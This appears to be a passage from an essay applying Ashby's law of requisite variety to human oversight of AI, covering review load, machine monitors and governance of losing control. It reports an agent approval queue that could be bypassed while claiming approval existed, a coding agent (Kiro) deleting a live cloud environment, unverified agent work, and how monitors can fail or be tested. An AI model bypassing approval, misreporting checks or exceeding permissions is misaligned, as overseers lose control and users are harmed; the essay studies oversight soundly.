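The option to stop an AI also has to work. Ashby's table is fixed before play begins, so D can pick a row but can't remove one of R's columns. An AI might be able to remove one of its overseer's options. For example, a chess queen on an open board has up to 27 moves, which together with the option to pass give the player about 4.8 bits of choice. If the queen is completely boxed in, the player can only pass and has 0 bits of choice, although the rules haven't changed. The other player can cause this by trying to win, without being hostile.

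Ordinary software faults can have the same effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a queue its author built to hold an agent's actions until a person approved them. An audit found ways around it, including scripts that carried on when a required component was missing. The system could report that approval existed while an action bypassed the reviewer. The reviewer was supposed to be able to approve or reject each action, but for those that bypassed the queue, both choices led to the same outcome.

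Overseers can also keep the ability to stop an AI but find that using it would do too much harm. If a hospital comes to run its wards through an AI, switching the system off may harm patients, so stopping it may no longer be acceptable. For an extreme case, Yampolskiy quotes the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people in a campaign against modern technology. It describes people so dependent on machines that turning them off "would amount to suicide". In both cases the overseers have as many responses as before, but stopping has become a worse option. People can partly prevent this by keeping another way of doing the work.

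### Total information and its rate

Premise 4 mentions both a number and a speed, which have different consequences. A slow channel can carry any amount of information given enough time, so slow overseers will delay an AI that waits for their answers, but it won't escape them. Fowler writes that people would lose control even of an AGI that wanted them to keep it, because they think too slowly, but such an AGI could wait. The conclusion needs a further premise, either that waiting is itself harmful, as it would be during a cyberattack, or that the people running the system won't accept the delay. The second possibility concerns money and competition, and seems to merit more worry than the arithmetic.

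Fowler's fourth scenario needs only a fixed total. Developers already train models on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) estimates that each comparison yields about 1 to 2 bits. A simple choice between two answers can give at most 1 bit, so the higher figure requires a finer scale. If the paper's assumptions hold, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the gap, in bits, between the distinctions the AI can draw and those a person can. A gap of a million bits would take at least half a million comparisons by its formula, a large but finite number.

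*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) also models human feedback as a channel, but is less encouraging. It argues that more labels may not be enough when the limit is people's capacity to judge and express what they want. Once the useful signal fills the channel, further training fits the quirks of the feedback, which is how the paper interprets flattery of users. It leaves open how large the capacity is in any real case.

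Whether a fixed total is enough depends on whether people can ever stop checking. The commenter who questioned Murfet thought that people need to keep control only until they are reasonably sure that AIs share their values. In the thread *Is restricting human agency fine if humans have little control*, Murfet writes that it is probably impossible to know whether alignment is complete. If he is right, checking has to continue for as long as the AI runs, and the rate of checking matters again. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses Ashby's law to argue against relying on a single audit, because the audit happens once while a fleet of agents keeps producing new behaviour. It describes its reasoning as "an application, not an information-theoretic proof", a description that would also fit Fowler's and Murfet's arguments.

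### An invented example, and the present load

The following numbers are invented. Ten reviewers oversee a company's coding agents, which send them 600 questions an hour. Each question has eight possible answers, one of which is right. If all eight are equally likely, settling a question takes 3 bits, so settling all 600 takes 1,800 bits of selection an hour. Each reviewer can settle 30 questions an hour, so the team supplies at most 900 bits and leaves at least half the questions unanswered.

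Suppose that the right answer is "go ahead" 90 per cent of the time, and that the other seven answers share the remaining 10 per cent equally. The entropy falls to 0.75 bits a question, or 450 bits an hour, which is half of what the team could supply. The reviewers still can't keep up, because they can read only 300 questions an hour and don't know which are routine until they have read them.

A filter that recognised and answered the routine questions would solve this. It would supply 281 bits an hour and leave the reviewers 60 questions with seven possible answers each, or about 168 bits. But if the agents became five times as busy and nothing else changed, the filter would pass on 300 questions an hour, which would take up all the reviewers' time. Beyond that, the team would need more people, a better filter, or agents that asked fewer questions.

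Published figures don't allow the same calculation for a real company. Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that about 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the production code. That percentage doesn't measure how varied the human decisions were. Deciding whether to approve a change as it stands supplies at most 1 bit, while redirecting a whole design could take hundreds.

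A person's involvement also does not guarantee that anyone checked the work. *Soei* (2026) examined records of coding agents in which every episode had a human at the end, and about one in four episodes that changed code still ended unverified. A reviewer who approves everything supplies 0 bits of information, regardless of how many changes they review.

### Machines as regulators

The most serious gap in the overseer argument is that premise 4 limits what people can do, but the conclusion needs a limit on what people can do with their tools. None of Fowler's four scenarios has people relying on separate machines to do the overseeing, although the simulated brains come close. Ashby's twenty mechanics relied on machines in this way when they maintained air-conditioners instead of adjusting 2,000 rooms by hand. *The CASE Framework* (2026) finds the same idea among practitioners, who expect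 human review to fail at the speed and scale of AI agents and want machines to "absorb variety while humans set boundaries".

Overseers can easily hand some of their work to a machine. *Soei* proposes a verifier that checks for independent evidence that a change works, and whether that evidence is newer than the change. A machine can compare the dates of the evidence and the change, and a person can check this rule once instead of checking every change. Deciding whether the evidence is any good takes more judgement, so for that the overseers need a machine whose choices they would endorse.

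Such a machine must get its information from the situation itself. An air-conditioner does this by measuring the room's temperature, but a monitor that reads only an agent's own account of its work will miss whatever the account leaves out. The monitor's mistakes must also be rare enough for people to deal with. If the filter in the invented example wrongly passed one in a hundred unusual questions as routine, it would let through about 14 a day. That might be tolerable for untidy code but disastrous for leaked passwords. Finally, the monitor shouldn't fail in the same cases as the system it watches, which is a risk if both are copies of one model.

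The mechanics also find out when an air-conditioner breaks, because the room gets hot and somebody complains. This advantage is harder to reproduce, because a broken monitor may stop raising alarms and so look the same as a working one with nothing to report. Overseers can test for this by planting known faults in the agents' work and counting how many the monitor catches. The test is informative only if the planted faults are realistic enough that the monitor can't tell them from real ones.

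## Variety in governance accounts of losing control

The overseer argument is about whether people can keep control of an AI, while *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) is about whether people can still get what they want once AI is around. It defines control as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of states, that somebody wants. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway, and an honest lottery player doesn't control the draw. A delivery company can control its deliveries even though its drivers decide how to drive.

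On this account, anyone in control needs four things. They must be able to set goals and revise them when circumstances change. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. They need requisite variety, which the paper describes as enough capacity to deal with disturbances. The people and machines working for them must also have goals that fit well enough with their own.

Ashby's theory is narrower, because it assumes that somebody has already settled the goal. When Ashby does include a person who chooses the goal, C, the regulator R obeys that person. C has complete control if R can bring about whichever outcome C chooses. Chin and colleagues add that C can lose the ability to choose, as when a parliament is too deadlocked to pass a law.

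### What a system can do and what it will do

Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety (what a system can do) from effective variety (what it will do). A heating system may be powerful enough for a blizzard, but if the owner has capped its output to save fuel, the room will still get cold. They also mention the Swiss air force, which in 2014 flew only during business hours, so Switzerland had to call on the French and Italians when an incident happened outside those hours.

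In some governance accounts, Ashby's law refers to effective variety. Ashby is less definite, since he writes of the moves that R, the regulator, "uses, or has available". Both readings give a true minimum for the number of outcomes, but counting only the moves used can give a higher one. Suppose there are twelve disturbances, and any given response leads to a different outcome for each. A regulator with four responses must let through at least three outcomes. If it uses only two, it must let through at least six.

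The paper also counts bad decisions as a lack of effective variety, but Ashby's measure does not. The muddled player who always gets *c* uses all three responses, and so has enough variety by that measure.

### Freedom and alignment

Giving subordinates more freedom lets them deal with more problems, but also gives them more ways to act against their employer's wishes. Chin and colleagues see this as a trade-off between variety and alignment. Rules that keep a driver's conduct in line with the company's goals usually reduce the driver's effective variety, though they accept that alignment sometimes requires more variety.

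A delivery company can ban its drivers from stealing parcels without making deliveries harder, but if it bans them from leaving the planned route, they can't go around a road closed by snow. The company faces a trade-off only when the same freedom has good and bad uses. For example, a driver who is allowed to leave the route can use that freedom to avoid the snow or to run private errands.

AI agents present the same problem. According to the paper, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rewrote a cloud environment in December 2025, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Denying the agent permission to delete anything would have prevented this, but also routine work that involves deletion. A narrower rule, such as requiring approval before the agent deletes a live system, would block much less of that work.

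### Power and variety

Chin and colleagues treat many kinds of shortage as insufficient variety, including a heater too weak for a blizzard, a fire hose that doesn't reach the building, and a guard who passes a door only every three minutes, which gives an intruder time to force it. Ashby's law counts distinguishable responses, however strong or weak they are, so Chin and colleagues misread it when they write that it is about whether the magnitude of an action is sufficient.

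An invented example shows when power can be turned into variety. Suppose that each kilowatt of heating keeps a room 5°C warmer than the air outside. The outdoor temperature is 20, 15, 10, 5 or 0°C, which is 2.32 bits of variety, and the room should be at 20°C. Each heater below holds one setting until the weather changes:

| Heater | Number of settings | Outdoor temperatures it can't handle |
|---|---|---|
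| 0 to 3 kW, in steps of 1 kW | 4 (2 bits) | 0°C |
| 0 to 4 kW, in steps of 1 kW | 5 (2.32 bits) | none |
| 0 to 3 kW, in steps of 0.5 kW | 7 (2.81 bits) | 0°C |
| 0 or 4 kW | 2 (1 bit) | 15, 10 and 5°C |

Adding a fourth kilowatt to the first heater gives it a fifth setting, and that setting is the one it lacked. Here more power does mean more useful variety. But the third heater has more variety than the weather and still fails at 0°C, because none of its seven settings is strong enough. The last heater has plenty of power and too few settings. (A real thermostat gets round this by switching on and off, which produces many average outputs from two settings.)

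The number of settings needed also depends on the goal. Ashby treats continuous changes as a series of finite steps, and somebody has to decide how large a step matters. If the outdoor temperature can be anything from 0 to 20°C and the room must stay within 2°C of its target, five well-chosen settings are enough, since each covers a range of four degrees. If the room must stay within 1°C, it takes ten.

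The same test applies to the paper's example of a defence system that can shoot down any one missile but not 1,000 at once, which it calls a combinatorial explosion. But if the missiles are identical and follow the same path, they all require the same response, and the defenders just have too few interceptors.

Norman and Bar-Yam (2016), in *Special Operations Forces*, address this gap by adding a second requirement, that a response must match a disturbance in scale as well as in variety. The muscular and immune systems, for example, can't replace each other, because dodging a car takes many muscle fibres pulling together, while fighting bacteria takes immune cells that act largely independently, each on what it finds nearby.

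They also argue that the two requirements compete. Suppose that ten lorries can each go to either of two towns. If the drivers decide separately, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements, or 10 bits. If all ten must travel together, there are only two arrangements, or 1 bit, but the lorries can bring enough sandbags to stop a flood. A company that enforces a single plan on its drivers gives up variety in the same way.

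Norman and Bar-Yam conclude that central command suits large operations, but that local problems need people on the spot who can make their own decisions, because small details get lost on their way up a hierarchy. They therefore recommend more autonomy for special forces. The arithmetic shows what is lost when orders come from the center, but not that soldiers would use more freedom well.

Their requirement corrects the mistake of comparing the number of disturbances with the number of responses without filling in Ashby's table of outcomes. It doesn't correct his theorem, because the table already allows for a response that is too weak. In that case, the row for 0°C would contain no cell with the desired temperature.

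### How AI changes the balance

AI can change both how much people are able to do and how much they have to deal with. Chin and colleagues use the payments company Klarna as an example of the first. In 2024 Klarna reported that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for its staff. The assistant was faster at common questions, but when the company shrank its workforce it lost people who could answer unusual ones, and service on those cases got worse. Klarna later resumed hiring.

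Individuals can lose abilities too. In one cited experiment, people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. They solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. The loss appears when the assistant is gone, so it matters most for skills that people will need without one.

AI adds to what people have to deal with when it makes disturbances easy to produce. Anyone can now produce fake evidence with little effort, and a court needs far more effort to check it. Academic journals face a similar problem with large numbers of poor papers. A court has to tell real evidence from fake, but it doesn't have to match everything an image generator can do.

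This change of target removes a step from the overseer argument, because people have to cope with whatever blocks their goals, whether or not they can match the AI. It also means that people can lose control to AI far below superintelligence; a court, for example, can stop working properly without any AI seizing control of it.

That conclusion comes partly from a broad definition. The authors count missing a train as a loss of control, and by that standard AI has obviously caused many such losses. They recognise this, and say that whether people can recover matters more. Klarna, for example, could hire again. An AI that worked to stop people recovering would be a different kind of problem, and its abilities would matter again because it could adapt to each attempt to recover. The authors leave such opponents to further work.

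Their recommendations are mostly about keeping recovery possible:

- **Individuals** can afford to lose some skills to AI if they gain others that leave them more capable overall, as people who buy matches no longer need to make fire with sticks. They should keep using their own judgement when they work with AI.
- **Organisations** should give AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps. When it does worse than whatever it replaced, they should move it back to its previous role, so they need a fallback plan.
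- **Humanity** should avoid depending on a few similar models with the same blind spots. Three companies supplied an estimated 88 per cent of the business market for access to language models in late 2025. The authors suggest obligations that increase with a company's importance to the whole system, as rules for the largest banks do, and support for new competitors.

The third recommendation uses variety in Ashby's original sense. If ten hospitals all use the same model, a flaw in it can affect all ten on the same day, whereas if each uses a different model, a flaw in one affects only one hospital. But ten products built on one underlying model may share its flaws, so counting companies or brands could overstate the variety.

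### What it would take to count

Chin and colleagues don't count variety in any of these cases. To count it for a government agency, someone would have to settle which outcomes are acceptable and which responses the agency would actually use, and then fill in Ashby's table.

Listing the possibilities is feasible for some narrow jobs. Ashby describes a railway signalman who must handle several trains at once. The disturbance is the whole pattern of arriving trains, the responses are patterns of signals and points, and an outcome is acceptable only if no trains collide. The track layout is known, so an analyst could in principle make the list.

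People disagree about a state's goals and can't foresee many of the disturbances it will face. To count the disturbances, they would also have to decide what counts as one. Fake evidence, for example, could be counted by document or by method of forgery, and the first count could be thousands of times larger. The number of methods is more useful if one test exposes every document forged by the same method.

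Most of the paper's recommendations don't depend on these numbers. For example, a company can introduce AI gradually and watch how customers fare without measuring anything in bits. But without a count, people tend to diagnose insufficient variety only after something has failed, and other diagnoses may fit equally well. The paper itself gives two diagnoses for the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. It describes the failure of a rubber seal to cope with the cold as insufficient variety, and the conflict between NASA's goals of launching quickly and launching safely as misalignment.

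They write that, in an extreme scenario, AI might introduce more variety than any human system could deal with. This claim does need a count because it compares two quantities, but they don't estimate either one.

### Adding capacity to government

Similar reasoning appears in policy writing that doesn't draw on Ashby. In *Agile AI governance*, an article for the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in January 2026, Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga write that a system designed for periodic compliance can't keep pace with learning AI systems or match their complexity. They recommend continuous monitoring, including automated attempts to make a model misbehave, and rules that adapt to what the monitoring finds. Banifatemi works for the technology company Cognizant, and the article gives the company's monitoring product as an example.

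They don't mention variety, so connecting their argument to the law is an interpretation. On that reading, an annual audit resembles the guard who passes a door every three minutes. Continuous monitoring would close the gap between checks, but an agency also needs to be able to act on what it learns. Ashby distinguishes restrictions on what a regulator can sense, such as a wet windscreen that blocks a driver's view, from restrictions on what it can do, such as a ship's stuck rudder. An agency that learned of every fault within a minute, but could only issue a fine at the end of the year, would still be restricted in what it could do.

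In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose a way to add capacity of both kinds. They argue that traditional governance tools are poorly matched to the demands of governing AI. Legislatures struggle to turn laws into technical requirements, while leaving the requirements to industry takes choices about values away from elected governments. Instead, a government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators. Companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. A private regulator for banks might build AI tools to sample transactions automatically.

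Hadfield and Clark present this plan as a response to technical and democratic deficits, and the link to variety is again an interpretation. The plan would put a government in the position of Ashby's mechanics. It would no longer need a response to each fault in each AI system, but it would need to recognise when a private regulator was failing and be able to replace it. Failure is easier to recognise when the regulator is judged on something measurable, such as a fraud rate, than on an outcome nobody can measure well.

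The plan also faces the trade-off between variety and alignment. Private regulators could invent methods that a government agency might never try, but they would depend on fees from the companies they regulate, and a company might prefer a lenient regulator to a good one. Hadfield and Clark rely on licences, audits and rules for competition to prevent this, and they accept that regulatory markets won't work in all circumstances.
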